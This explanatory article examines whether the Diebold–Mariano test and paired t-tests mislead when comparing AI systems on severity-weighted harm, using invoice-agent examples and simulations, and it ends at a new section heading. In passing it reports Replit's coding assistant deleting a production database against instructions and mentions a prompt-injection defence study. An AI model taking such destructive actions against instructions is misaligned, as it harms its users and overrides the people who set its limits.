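# Comparing two AI systems on severity-weighted harm: does the Diebold–Mariano test mislead when a few incidents dominate the loss?

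## What is being compared when two AI systems are scored on severity-weighted harm?

The Diebold–Mariano test is a statistical test of whether two methods have the same average loss. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published it in 1995 to compare forecasts, where the loss is usually a function of the forecast error, such as its square. The same arithmetic works for other kinds of loss, so an evaluator who assigns a loss to every task that two AI systems attempt can use it to test whether one system does more harm on average than the other. Evaluators of language models already use a similar method, the paired comparison of two models on the same set of questions. Both methods compare the observed difference with a cut-off from the normal distribution. That cut-off rests on assumptions that a few very large losses can violate.

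Suppose a company tries two AI agents, programs built on a language model that carry out tasks on their own, on the same 1,000 supplier invoices. Agent A makes a small mistake on 100 of them, and each mistake costs €50. Agent B handles 999 invoices correctly but pays the remaining one, for €40,000, to a fraudster. A makes 100 times as many mistakes as B, but B's single mistake costs the company eight times as much as A's combined €5,000.

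A task's loss is its severity-weighted harm score, which is either an amount of money or a severity weight, and is zero when nothing goes wrong. The loss differential, d, is A's score minus B's score on the same task. For the two invoice agents, d is +€50 on 100 invoices, −€40,000 on one and zero on the other 899. Its average is −€35 per invoice, so A was cheaper.

Some tasks are hard for every system, so evaluators subtract one system's score from the other's on each task, which removes the variation the two share. In a worked example, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, shows that this pairing cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third when the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Pairing would barely reduce the variance for the invoice agents, because B's one disaster fell on an invoice that A handled correctly.

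### Why evaluators weight by severity

Most tests of AI agents record a pass or a fail. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) point out in *Priced, not passed* that such tests treat a missed error of 40,000 Brazilian reais the same as one of 400. They had AI agents audit the books of simulated Brazilian companies and priced the mistakes. A missed defect cost the fine or the expected tax bill that Brazilian law attaches to it, and a false alarm cost 250 reais of professional time.

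One of Theodoro and Theodoro's comparisons is a real counterpart to the invoice case, in that the system that was usually cheaper was more expensive on average. Across 60 simulated companies, adding an AI agent to a rule-based audit program lowered the average loss by 679 reais, but the combination had the higher loss in 45 of the 54 companies where the two differed. The agent found 9 more defects, worth roughly 7,900 reais each (own calculation), and raised 123 false alarms. The 95% interval for the average saving ran from −95 to +1,609 reais, so it remains uncertain whether adding the agent lowers the average loss, and they class the result as exploratory.

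The argument for weighting harm by severity is strongest for agents that can act. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that an accuracy score counts a harmless formatting error the same as deleting files. They cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database against instructions. Insurers have a similar complaint. According to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a pass/fail score doesn't show the value of the assets at stake or the size of the worst losses.

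Counting incidents without weighting them by severity can favour the more harmful system. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, tested a defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text an agent reads. For one model, the defence cut the share of successful attacks from 48% to 40%, but the number of episodes in the two most severe categories rose from one to three. A rise of two episodes could easily be due to chance, but severity-weighted comparisons often have to rely on such small numbers because severe incidents are rare.

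Somebody has to choose the severity weights. Money is a natural scale for financial harm. For other harms, evaluators assign numbers, as in the medical benchmark *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. Averaging these numbers makes sense only if a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. For this reason, Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed framework for decisions to deploy AI, warns against coding ranked severity levels as numbers and averaging them. Even when harm is measured in money, the ranking can depend on the prices used. In the Brazilian study, the average favours the combined system only if a false alarm costs less than about 581 reais.

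### The average in the sample and the expected loss

A's €35 advantage over B comes from 1,000 past invoices, but the buyer is choosing a system for future ones. That choice depends on the expected loss, which is the average loss per task over everything the system would face in use, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Srivastava splits expected loss into the probability that a task goes wrong, the probability that the failure then causes harm despite the safeguards, and the average severity of that harm. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, similarly defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.

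Agent A's sample average is a good guide to its expected loss. The agent erred on 10% of invoices at €50 each, or €5 per invoice, and 100 errors are enough to estimate the error rate fairly well. Agent B erred once. If its true rate of paying fraudsters is 1 invoice in 1,000, its expected loss is €40 per invoice, eight times A's. If the true rate is 1 in 8,000, its expected loss is €5, the same as A's, and the company was unlucky to see such a payment at all, since the chance of at least one in 1,000 invoices is about 12% (own calculation). The trial data cannot firmly distinguish between these two rates, although B is a bad purchase at the first and as good as A at the second.

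To generalize from the test tasks to future ones, statisticians treat the test tasks as random draws from a much larger pool, which Miller calls a super-population of questions. For right-or-wrong benchmarks, *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise separates accuracy on the benchmark's questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. It notes that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Generalizing this way works only to the extent that the test tasks resemble the later ones. If real invoices include fraud attempts and the trial's invoices did not, no statistical test can make up for the omission.

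The Diebold–Mariano test compares only expected loss, and a buyer may care about more than that. A small firm that could not survive a €40,000 loss would prefer A to B even if both cost €5 per invoice in expectation. Rabanser and colleagues leave their safety score out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% can still have a respectable average.

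### How a test reaches its verdict

The test's null hypothesis is that the two systems have equal expected losses, so the expected value of d is zero. Even if this is true, the average of d in a sample will almost never be exactly zero, so the evaluator needs to know how far from zero chance alone could move it.

The standard error is the typical distance between the sample average and the expected value if one repeated the whole evaluation with fresh tasks. To estimate it, the evaluator computes the variance of d, which is the average squared distance of the individual values from their mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, and dividing that by the square root of the number of tasks gives the standard error. For the invoice trial, the standard deviation of d is €1,265 and the standard error is €40 (own calculation). The Diebold–Mariano test uses a standard error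 that also allows for correlation between successive observations.

The test statistic is the average divided by its standard error, here −35/40, or about −0.87. If the statistic falls beyond a cut-off called the critical value, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the systems differ. For a two-sided test at the customary 5% level, the standard critical values are ±1.96. Since −0.87 lies between them, the evaluator does not conclude that A and B differ, although B lost eight times as much money.

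The number 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem. The loss differential on a single invoice takes one of a few values, so its distribution is far from normal. But if many companies each ran a long enough trial, their average differentials would be approximately normally distributed around the expected value, whatever the distribution of the individual losses. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so when the null hypothesis is true, the test statistic should fall outside ±1.96 in only about 5% of trials.

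The theorem requires observations that are independent or nearly so, and Miller writes that the method suits evaluations with "scores with finite variance and a large number of questions". Right-or-wrong scores always have finite variance because they stay between 0 and 1. Losses in money have no fixed upper limit, and if enormous losses are frequent enough, the variance is infinite.

"Large" is also vague. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, a paper on error bars for language-model tests, simulated right-or-wrong benchmarks with 100 questions and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They advise against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred questions. Their scores could only be 0 or 1, so there were no extreme values. The invoice losses need far more observations.

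### Two ways to be wrong

The false rejection rate is how often a test finds a difference when the two expected losses are equal, and for a 5% test it should be 5%. Power is how often the test detects a difference that does exist, and it rises with the number of tasks and the size of the difference. In Miller's example, an evaluator needs about 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3 percentage points between two models. That figure assumes scores between 0 and 1 and relies on the normal approximation.

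The invoice example shows how far both quantities can drift. Suppose A errs at random on 10% of invoices and we know the true rate at which B makes its €40,000 mistake. The table gives the results of a two-sided 5% test over many trials of 1,000 invoices each (own calculation).

| How often B loses €40,000 | Expected loss per invoice | Test declares B cheaper | Test declares no difference | Test declares A cheaper |
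|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 invoice in 8,000 | A €5, B €5 | 88% | 12% | almost never |
| 1 invoice in 1,000 | A €5, B €40 | 37% | 63% | 0.4% |

In the first row the null hypothesis is true, but the test rejects it in 88% of trials instead of 5%. Most trials of 1,000 invoices contain no large loss. In those trials B looks faultless, d averages about +€5, and the estimated standard error is only €0.47, so the test statistic exceeds 10. The true standard error, which accounts for the rare payment to a fraudster, is about €14.

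In the second row, B really is eight times as costly, but the test correctly identifies it as worse in only 0.4% of trials. The statistic falls below −1.96 only when at least five of the 1,000 invoices produce large losses. In more than a third of trials, the test gives what looks like strong evidence for the wrong agent.

The variance in this example is finite because no loss exceeds €40,000, so a long enough trial would solve the problem. At a rate of 1 in 8,000, a trial of 400,000 invoices would contain about 50 of the large losses, and the standard critical values would work reasonably well. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) shows, however, that when the loss differential has infinite variance, the test statistic does not approach a normal distribution no matter how much data the analyst collects. In the paper's simulations, a nominal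 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis up to 70% of the time, regardless of sample size.

Their data were economic, and their application was to forecasts of exchange-rate risk. Whether the standard critical values mislead in a comparison of two AI systems depends on whether the variance of the systems' losses is finite and, if it is, whether an evaluation of realistic length contains enough of the rare, severe incidents to estimate it.

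## How does the Diebold–Mariano test work, and what does it assume?

Economists often have two forecasts of the same quantity, such as next year's inflation, and want to know whether one is really more accurate. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, the first version of their 1995 article, Diebold and Mariano (1991) proposed a test that required fewer assumptions about the data than earlier ones. The loss does not have to be squared error, and it can penalize a forecast that is too high more than one that is too low by the same amount. The errors may be correlated over time and between the two forecasts, and they need not be normally distributed. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) credit the test's quick success to this generality and to its simplicity, since it is essentially a t-statistic with a more robust standard error.

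Most harm scores are zero and none are negative, so they are far from normally distributed, but that alone does not rule out the test.

### From ten differentials to a test statistic

Suppose a company runs two new agents, again called A and B, side by side on the same invoices for ten weeks. It adds up each agent's losses every week and subtracts B's total from A's. In thousands of euros, the ten differentials are 5, 7, 4, 0, −3, −1, 2, 6, 8 and 2. Their mean, d̄, is 3, so B was cheaper by €3,000 a week. (All figures for this example are own calculations.)

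The ten values are not independent. The differential is above its mean in the first three weeks, below it in the next four and above it again in weeks eight and nine. Such runs could arise if a batch of difficult invoices, or a fraud campaign that one agent handles badly, lasts for several weeks. Ten values correlated in this way contain less information than ten independent ones, so the standard error of their mean should be larger.

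The Diebold–Mariano test makes this adjustment through autocovariances. The autocovariance at lag j, written γⱼ, is the average product of two deviations from the mean that lie j weeks apart. It is positive when high values tend to follow high values. At lag 0 it is simply the variance. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the individual variances plus the covariance of every pair, counted twice. Dividing by the number of observations, n, and letting n grow gives the long-run variance:

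ω² = γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + 2γ₃ + …

The standard error of the mean is ω/√n, and the test statistic is the mean divided by an estimate of that standard error:

DM = d̄ / (ω̂/√n)

If the expected differential is zero and the assumptions hold, DM has approximately a standard normal distribution, and the evaluator compares it with ±1.96.

Ignoring the autocovariances can cause too many false rejections. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring weeks is 0.5 and halves with each further week. The long-run variance is then three times the ordinary variance, so a test that used the ordinary variance would reject a true null hypothesis about 26% of the time instead of 5%, even with normally distributed data and a very large sample (own calculation).

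### How many lags to include

The formula for ω² has infinitely many terms, so the evaluator has to choose how many to use. Including every autocovariance in the sample would make the estimate exactly zero, because deviations from the sample mean add up to zero.

For forecasts h steps ahead, Diebold and Mariano included the autocovariances up to lag h − 1, all at full weight. They stopped there because the errors of good forecasts are not correlated at longer lags. For example, good two-quarter-ahead forecasts made in successive quarters share one quarter's surprises, so their errors are correlated only at lag 1. In the ten weeks of invoices, γ̂₀ is 11.8 and γ̂₁ is 6.2. Stopping after one lag gives a long-run variance of 11.8 + 2 × 6.2 = 24.2, and DM is 1.93, just short of the cut-off.

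With full weights, the estimated variance can be negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. In simulations of forecasts made six steps ahead, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found negative estimates about 20% of the time with 16 observations and more than 40% of the time with eight, though rarely with 64. Diebold and Mariano had expected negative estimates to be rare and suggested treating them as zero. That makes the statistic infinite, so a two-sided test always rejects.

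The usual remedy is Whitney Newey and Kenneth West's 1987 estimator, which gives less weight to longer lags and cannot produce a negative variance. With m lags, the autocovariance at lag j gets the weight 1 − j/(m + 1). With one lag, the weight on γ̂₁ is one half, so the long-run variance for the invoices is 11.8 + 6.2 = 18.0. The standard error falls to 1.34 and DM rises to 2.24, which is above 1.96, so two standard versions of the test give opposite results on the same ten weeks.

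The choice of lag is harder to justify for AI agents because a comparison of losses has no forecast horizon, so the evaluator has to judge how long a disturbance lasts. Software may not prompt for this choice. In Aptech's *dmTest*, a function for the econometrics program GAUSS, the default horizon of 1 leaves out every autocovariance. Real Statistics' *Diebold-Mariano Test*, a guide for spreadsheet users, gives a rule of thumb that sets the horizon h to one plus the cube root of n. For ten weeks, this gives two lags and a Newey–West DM statistic of 2.18.

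### The small-sample correction

In 1997 David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed two changes for short series, which Harvey and colleagues restate in their later paper. They multiply DM by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

to offset the bias in the estimated variance. They also replace the normal critical values with those of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which are larger when n is small.

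With ten weeks and h = 2, the multiplier is 0.85 and the critical value is 2.26. The Newey–West statistic drops from 2.24 to 1.90, and the evaluator no longer rejects the null hypothesis. The table compares the versions, including one that ignores serial correlation.

| Version of the test | Standard error (€ thousand) | Statistic | Critical value | Reject equal losses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test, no serial correlation | 1.15 | 2.62 | 2.26 | Yes |
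| One lag at full weight | 1.56 | 1.93 | 1.96 | No |
| One lag, Newey–West | 1.34 | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| One lag, Newey–West, corrected | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.26 | No |

The corrected version is the most cautious and, with ten observations, the easiest to defend. But the correction depends only on the number of observations and the horizon, not on how unevenly the losses are distributed. In a trial of 1,000 independent invoices, the multiplier is 0.9995 and the critical value is 1.962, so the correction would have barely changed the test for the agent that occasionally pays €40,000 to a fraudster.

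### What the standard critical values assume

The usual justification for ±1.96 is a central limit theorem for dependent data that Ildar Ibragimov proved in 1962. The theorem, as Frederiksen and colleagues state it, has three main requirements.

The series must be stationary, meaning its probability distribution does not change over time. If a company replaces agent A's underlying model in week six, the series probably violates this condition.

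The series must also be mixing, so that observations far apart are nearly independent. The mixing coefficient αₖ measures the dependence that remains at distance k. It is the largest possible covariance between two quantities bounded between −1 and 1, one computed from the series up to a given time and the other from the series k or more steps later. Mixing means that αₖ shrinks to zero as k grows.

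Finally, the loss differential d must meet a condition slightly stronger than finite variance. The expected value of |d| raised to the power 2 + ε must be finite for some positive number ε, however small.

The theorem links the last two requirements by requiring that the sum of αₖ^(ε/(2 + ε)) over all distances k be finite. A heavier tail therefore requires the dependence to fade faster. If d has four finite moments, αₖ only needs to fall somewhat faster than 1/k². If d has only 2.1, αₖ must fall faster than 1/k²¹ (own calculation). Many standard time-series models easily meet both of these decay conditions, because their mixing coefficients shrink by a roughly constant factor at each step. The moment condition is usually more restrictive.

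The moment condition holds when the tail index κ is above 2 and fails otherwise. For independent observations, the classical central limit theorem requires only a finite variance, which is a slightly weaker condition. Diebold and Mariano allow non-normal errors, so the differentials can be skewed, lumpy or mostly zero, but extreme values must be rare enough for the variance to be finite.

The choice of loss function can decide whether the moment condition holds. Frederiksen and colleagues point out that squaring a forecast error halves its tail index. Errors with an index of 3 have finite variance, but their squares have an index of 1.5 and infinite variance. A severity scale that rose with the square of the money lost would halve the index in the same way. A scale with a fixed maximum, such as one whose worst category counts 24 points, always satisfies the condition.

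These requirements apply to the loss differential, not to each system's losses separately. If both agents pay the same fraudulent invoice, their losses cancel and d is zero, however large the payment.

Even when every condition holds, the theorem describes only what happens as the sample grows without limit, and gives no sample size at which ±1.96 becomes accurate. The earlier invoice trials met every condition, but 1,000 invoices were still far too few.

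### Independent tasks and grouped tasks

Most AI evaluations are not time series. The order of the questions in a benchmark is arbitrary, and if the tasks are independent, all the autocovariances beyond lag 0 are zero. The long-run variance is then the ordinary variance. With h = 1, the 1997 multiplier is √[(n − 1)/n]. This exactly offsets the difference between dividing the squared deviations by n, as the Diebold–Mariano test does, and dividing them by n − 1, as the usual sample variance does. The corrected statistic becomes

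√n × d̄ / s

where s is the sample standard deviation of d. This is the paired t-statistic, and its denominator, s/√n, is the paired standard error that Miller recommends for comparing two language models. For independent tasks, the corrected Diebold–Mariano test and the paired t-test are the same test.

Dependence returns when tasks belong to groups. A benchmark may ask several questions about one passage of text, and a red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, may try 20 variants of one attack. Miller handles such cases with clustered standard errors. The evaluator adds up the tasks' deviations from the mean differential within each group, squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of tasks.

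The ten invoice differentials illustrate this too. Suppose they came from five client companies, two from each, in the order listed. The group totals are 6, −2, −10, 2 and 4. Their squares sum to 160, so the clustered standard error is √160/10, or 1.26. Treating every differential as its own group gives 1.09.

Clustering for grouped tasks and the long-run variance for time series both add the covariances between related observations to the ordinary variance. Newey–West includes pairs that are close in time and gives nearer ones more weight, while Miller's formula includes every pair within a group at full weight.

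The adjustment can be large. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, where the ordinary formula gave 0.44. The benchmark was therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent questions (own calculation). These figures are for a single model's score. The adjustment may be smaller for the difference between two models' scores, because subtracting one from the other removes some of the difficulty that questions about the same passage share.

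With clustered standard errors, the test still uses normal critical values, but it treats the groups as the independent units. A red team that makes 2,000 attempts using 20 kinds of attack effectively has between 20 and 2,000 independent observations. If one kind of attack causes nearly all the severe harm, nearly all the data on the tail of the distribution come from a single group.

### Which tests AI evaluators use

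Many evaluators run no statistical test. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes the dominant practice as reporting one accuracy figure per model and declaring the higher one better. To show how this can mislead, Chandrahas reanalysed published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with about 14,000 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

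Evaluators who run significance tests often refer to Miller's paired method. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends it to more than two models, where repeated testing also raises the chance of a false rejection. In simulations with four equally good models and 400 questions, paired tests of all six pairs produced at least one false rejection 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level among the six tests, reduced this to 4%. On real data from six models and 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before a correction and three after it. All answers were scored as right or wrong, so these results don't show how the method performs on severity-weighted harm.

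Bowyer and colleagues tested the normal approximation on small benchmarks of this right-or-wrong kind. They drew a model's true accuracy at random between 0 and 1 and simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, which amounts to a false rejection rate of 7.5%. At 10 questions, their set-up implies coverage of only about 77% (own calculation).

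Part of the shortfall comes from benchmarks on which the model gets everything right or everything wrong, because the estimated variance is then zero and the interval shrinks to a point. In Bowyer and colleagues' set-up, every possible score is equally likely, so this happens with probability 2/11 for a benchmark of ten questions and 2/101 for one of 100 (own calculation). The interval fails in much the same way when an invoice trial happens to contain no large loss.

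Intervals for the difference between two models on the same questions also contained the true value too rarely in small samples, and clustering did not fix this for grouped questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with an explicit prior assumption about which accuracies are plausible. That assumption is easy to make for right-or-wrong scores, since accuracy must lie between 0 and 1. For losses in money, the evaluator would also need to assume how large the losses can be, because a small sample cannot show this.

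No published study appears to have used the Diebold–Mariano test to compare AI systems on harm or financial loss. Whether its critical values are reliable still matters to AI evaluators, because applying Miller's or Mandujano Reyes's paired tests to severity-weighted scores would mean running the same test.

*evalci*, Chandrahas's Python library, offers a permutation test that avoids the normal cut-off. The test flips the sign of each differential at random and counts how often the resulting mean is at least as far from zero as the real one. For the ten weeks of invoices, 40 of the 1,024 possible sign patterns give such a mean, so the p-value is 0.039 and the test rejects at the 5% level (own calculation). Like the paired t-test, it ignores the order of the weeks.

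The permutation test does no better when one rare loss dominates. Its null hypothesis is that the two systems are interchangeable on every task, which is stricter than equal expected loss. In the earlier invoice case where the two agents have equal expected losses, 88% of trials contain no €40,000 loss. In those trials, about 100 differentials are +€50 and none are negative. Randomly flipping the signs almost never produces such a lopsided result, so the permutation test also finds a significant difference (own calculation).

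## What does the test do when one or two incidents carry most of the loss?

If a very large incident falls within the sample, it inflates the standard error so much that the Diebold–Mariano test and the paired t-test rarely find a difference between the systems, even if there is one. If the incident falls outside the sample, the estimated standard error is far too small, and the tests can find a difference where there is none.

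### When the large incident is in the sample

Suppose two agents have equal losses on all but one of n tasks, and on that task one agent loses M and the other loses nothing. The mean loss differential is M/n. The sample standard deviation of the differentials is M/√n, so the standard error is also M/n. The t-statistic is therefore exactly 1, whatever the values of M and n.

In the trial of 1,000 invoices, agent B paid €40,000 to a fraudster, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic was −0.87. If B had paid €40 million instead, the statistic would have been −1.00 (own calculation), still well short of the test's cut-off.

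Jing, Shao and Zhou (2004), in *Saddlepoint approximation for Student's t-statistic with no moment conditions*, explain that an outlier dominates both the average and the measure of spread, so its influence on the t-statistic cancels out. They regard this as a strength, which it is if the outlier is a typing error. In a comparison of harm, though, the outlier may be the trial's most important result.

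With k incidents of equal size, all caused by the same agent, the average grows in proportion to k and the standard error in proportion to √k. The statistic is therefore about √k, which is 1.41 for two incidents, 1.73 for three and 2.00 for four, so it takes at least four to pass 1.96. The invoice trial needed five because A's small mistakes offset part of B's losses.

The evaluator has to run enough tasks to see those four incidents. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between B and a flawless agent, the trial must be long enough for B to cause about 5.5 large incidents on average. At a rate of 1 large incident in 10,000 tasks, that is about 55,000 tasks (own calculation).

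A given number of incidents produces a smaller test statistic when their sizes differ than when they are equal. Jing and colleagues give an identity for computing the t-statistic from only n and the ratio of the sum of the observations to the square root of the sum of their squares. In large samples, the statistic is nearly equal to this ratio as long as the ratio is small. The ratio is √k for k equal incidents and lower for k unequal ones. Suppose B's largest loss is €40,000, the next €20,000, and so on, each half the one before. The ratio then never exceeds √3, or about 1.73, so the test would not reject the null hypothesis however many such incidents B caused (own calculation).

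When tasks are grouped, many incidents in the same group can count as only one. Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts with each of 20 kinds of attack. One kind causes 50 equally severe incidents in one system, and nothing else goes wrong in either system. Treating the 2,000 attempts as independent gives a test statistic of about 7.2, but clustering the standard errors by kind of attack gives 1.03 (own calculation). The lower figure is appropriate for predicting how the systems would fare against new kinds of attack, since only one of the 20 kinds revealed a difference.

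### How a large shock removes the test's power

Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove a similar result for time series. In their model, the loss differential consists of a small constant difference, ordinary noise and a shock in a single period. The sum of the noise over T periods grows like √T, so the effect of the shock depends on how fast it grows relative to √T. A shock that grows more slowly makes no difference in the limit, but one that grows faster drives the absolute value of the Diebold–Mariano statistic to 1, and the test's power falls to zero.

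The test's allowance for serial correlation does not prevent this. Iacone and colleagues used a Newey–West-type estimate, which accounts for serial correlation through the autocovariances, but a lone shock contributes almost nothing to those because the neighbouring periods are ordinary.

They also ran 10,000 simulations of 80 periods each, in which two forecasters predicted a variable from noisy readings of the same underlying factor. When the error variance of the second forecaster's readings was four times the first's in every period, the Diebold–Mariano test found the difference in virtually every simulation. When the variance differed only in the last period, the test found almost nothing, and larger failures made it less likely to reject:

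| Error variance in the last period, relative to the first forecaster's | Diebold–Mariano test rejects | Fluctuation test rejects | S test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.2% | 4.4% | 16.7% |
| 4 times | 4.7% | 3.4% | 42.6% |
| 8 times | 3.4% | 2.1% | 67.2% |

The fluctuation test computes a similar statistic over a moving window, here 30% of the sample, and it fails for the same reason. The S test, which the econometrician Donald Andrews proposed in 2003, checks whether the last observation is unusual compared with the earlier ones. It detects the shock much more often, but the user has to know which period to examine, and finding an unusual period does not show which forecaster has the higher expected loss.

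In an example with real data, Iacone and colleagues compared estimates of current US nominal GDP growth from a survey of professional forecasters with a naive forecast of zero growth. For 2000 to 2019, the Diebold–Mariano statistic was −7.27, strongly in favour of the professionals. The first three quarters of 2020 included the pandemic's collapse and rebound, which the professionals tracked much better than the naive forecast did. Adding those quarters raised the professionals' average advantage in squared error about fivefold but raised its standard error about twentyfold (own calculation from the published error figures). The statistic therefore shrank to −1.92, which was no longer significant at the study's cut-off of ±2.03.

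Iacone and colleagues recommend excluding such short periods from the comparison. That makes sense for finding out which forecast is better in normal times, but an evaluator of harm who drops the worst incident is no longer comparing the two systems' expected losses.

### When the large incident is missing

Suppose agent A loses about $1,000 on every task, with a standard deviation of $100. Agent B usually loses nothing, but on 1 task in 10,000, at random, it loses $10 million. Both agents have an expected loss of $1,000 per task, so the null hypothesis is true. (All figures for this example are own calculations.)

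In a trial of 1,000 tasks, the expected number of $10 million losses is 0.1. The actual number closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, so the probability of no large loss is about e^(−0.1), or 90.5%.

As with the invoices, B then looks faultless, and A appears to cost $1,000 more per task, which overstates B's advantage by the full $1,000. The estimated standard error is about $3, so the test statistic exceeds 300, but the true standard error is about $3,160, roughly a thousand times larger.

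Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, gives a general formula for the first of these errors. Take observations with a mean of zero and remove those above a high threshold. The mean of the rest falls below zero by

P(above) × average size of those above / (1 − P(above))

where P(above) is the probability that an observation exceeds the threshold. For B's losses minus A's, this works out at $1,000. A trial without a large loss therefore gives a biased answer even if it represents the ordinary tasks perfectly.

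If one large loss does occur among the 1,000 tasks, B's average loss is $10,000 per task, ten times its expected loss. But the standard error is now about $10,000 too, so the statistic is −0.9 and the test does not reject.

The same calculation works for any number of tasks. Let λ be the expected number of large losses in the trial and K the number that actually occur. The average differential is $10 million × (λ − K)/n, and its standard error is about $10 million × √K/n. Dividing one by the other gives

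t ≈ (λ − K)/√K

When K is zero, the standard error reflects only A's small variations, and the test result favors B as the safer system. The formula gives the result for other values of K. The table gives the total Poisson probability of each result in a two-sided 5% test.

| Tasks | Expected large losses (λ) | Test falsely declares B safer | Test falsely declares A safer | Total false rejections |
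|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% | almost never | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 36.8% | 0.06% | 36.8% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 19.9% | 0.4% | 20.3% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 6.7% | 0.7% | 7.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 3.7% | 1.8% | 5.5% |

### Why the expected number of large incidents matters

As in the invoice example, the losses are capped, so their variance is finite. An evaluator who checked only for infinite variance would find no problem, but the test would give a false verdict in nine out of ten trials of 1,000 tasks. More data helps here, unlike in the infinite-variance case that Frederiksen and colleagues study, but the test can require an enormous amount.

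The formula for t doesn't include the size of the large loss or the number of tasks. A trial of 1,000 tasks with a 1-in-1,000 risk has the same false rejection rate as a trial of 10,000 tasks with a 1-in-10,000 risk, because both produce one large loss on average. Whether 10,000 tasks are enough therefore depends on how rare large losses are.

People who run experiments on websites face a similar problem with revenue, because a few customers spend far more than the rest. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, recommend a minimum sample of 355 times the square of the skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is. The rule is meant to keep the error rate on each side of a 5% test between 2% and 3%, close to the ideal 2.5%.

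For a loss of fixed size that occurs with a small probability p, the skewness is about 1/√p. The rule then requires 355/p tasks, enough to produce 355 large losses on average. For agent B, that is 3.55 million tasks (own calculation). The requirement is strict because it applies to each side separately. With 100 expected losses, the error rate is 3.7% on one side and 1.8% on the other, even though the total of 5.5% looks acceptable.

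The problem also arises with less extreme losses. Müller simulated t-tests of a true null hypothesis on several distributions with finite variance. In the worst case, 95% of the observations came from a narrow normal distribution and 5% from a much wider, lopsided one. The nominal 5% test rejected the null in 18.8% of samples of 50, 15.4% of samples of 100 and 9.6% of samples of 500. Those samples contain on average 2.5, 5 and 25 observations from the wider distribution (own calculation), so the error rate again fell as samples included more of the rare observations.

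Müller found similar results with real data. He drew samples of 100 incomes from each of 300 groups of US mortgage applicants and tested whether the mean equalled the group's true mean. The t-test's false rejection rate was below 10% in only about 40% of the groups. Incomes are far less concentrated than agent B's losses, so a sample of 100 can be too small even without the risk of a $10 million mistake.

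An evaluator cannot determine λ from a trial, because even if λ were 3, a sample would contain no large loss 5% of the time. Müller cites a more general 1956 result by Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage, which shows that without further assumptions, nobody can draw reliable conclusions about a mean from any number of independent observations, because a sufficiently rare and large value could always be missing. The evaluator therefore needs outside information, such as an upper limit on the loss or an assumption about the shape of the tail.

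### Which system benefits from the error

The false verdicts mostly favour B because its average loss and the estimated standard error rise and fall together. If a sample happens to contain fewer severe incidents for B than expected, both are too low, and a small apparent advantage looks highly significant. More severe incidents than expected make both too high, so even a large apparent disadvantage does not look significant. In trials of 10,000 tasks, false verdicts for B outnumber those for A by about 600 to one. With a million tasks, the ratio is still two to one.

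This bias arises only when the large losses fall mainly on one agent. Suppose two agents each independently carry a 1-in-10,000 risk of losing $10 million on each task, and otherwise lose nothing. The loss differentials are then symmetric, and in a trial of 10,000 tasks the test falsely rejects only 1.4% of the time (own calculation). Müller's simulations support this. For a symmetric distribution with a tail index of 3, where extreme values are fairly common, the t-test's false rejection rate stayed between 4.6% and 4.8% at all three sample sizes.

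Two versions of the same model may fail in similar ways and come close to this symmetric case. The test is more likely to mislead when one system makes frequent, small mistakes and the other seldom fails but fails badly. The second system then tends to look safer than it is, even when it is much worse. If B lost $10 million on 3 tasks in 10,000, its expected loss would be three times A's, but in 74% of trials of 1,000 tasks, an evaluator using the test would still conclude that B was safer. B would have to fail often enough to make its expected loss about 30 times A's before that share fell to 5% (own calculation).

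## What happens when the loss differential has infinite variance?

The invoice agents could lose at most €40,000 on a task, so a long enough trial would have brought the test's false rejection rate close to 5%. When the variance is infinite, more data does not close the gap. Its size then depends on how heavy the tails are and, above all, on whether one system causes most of the extreme losses.

### Power-law tails

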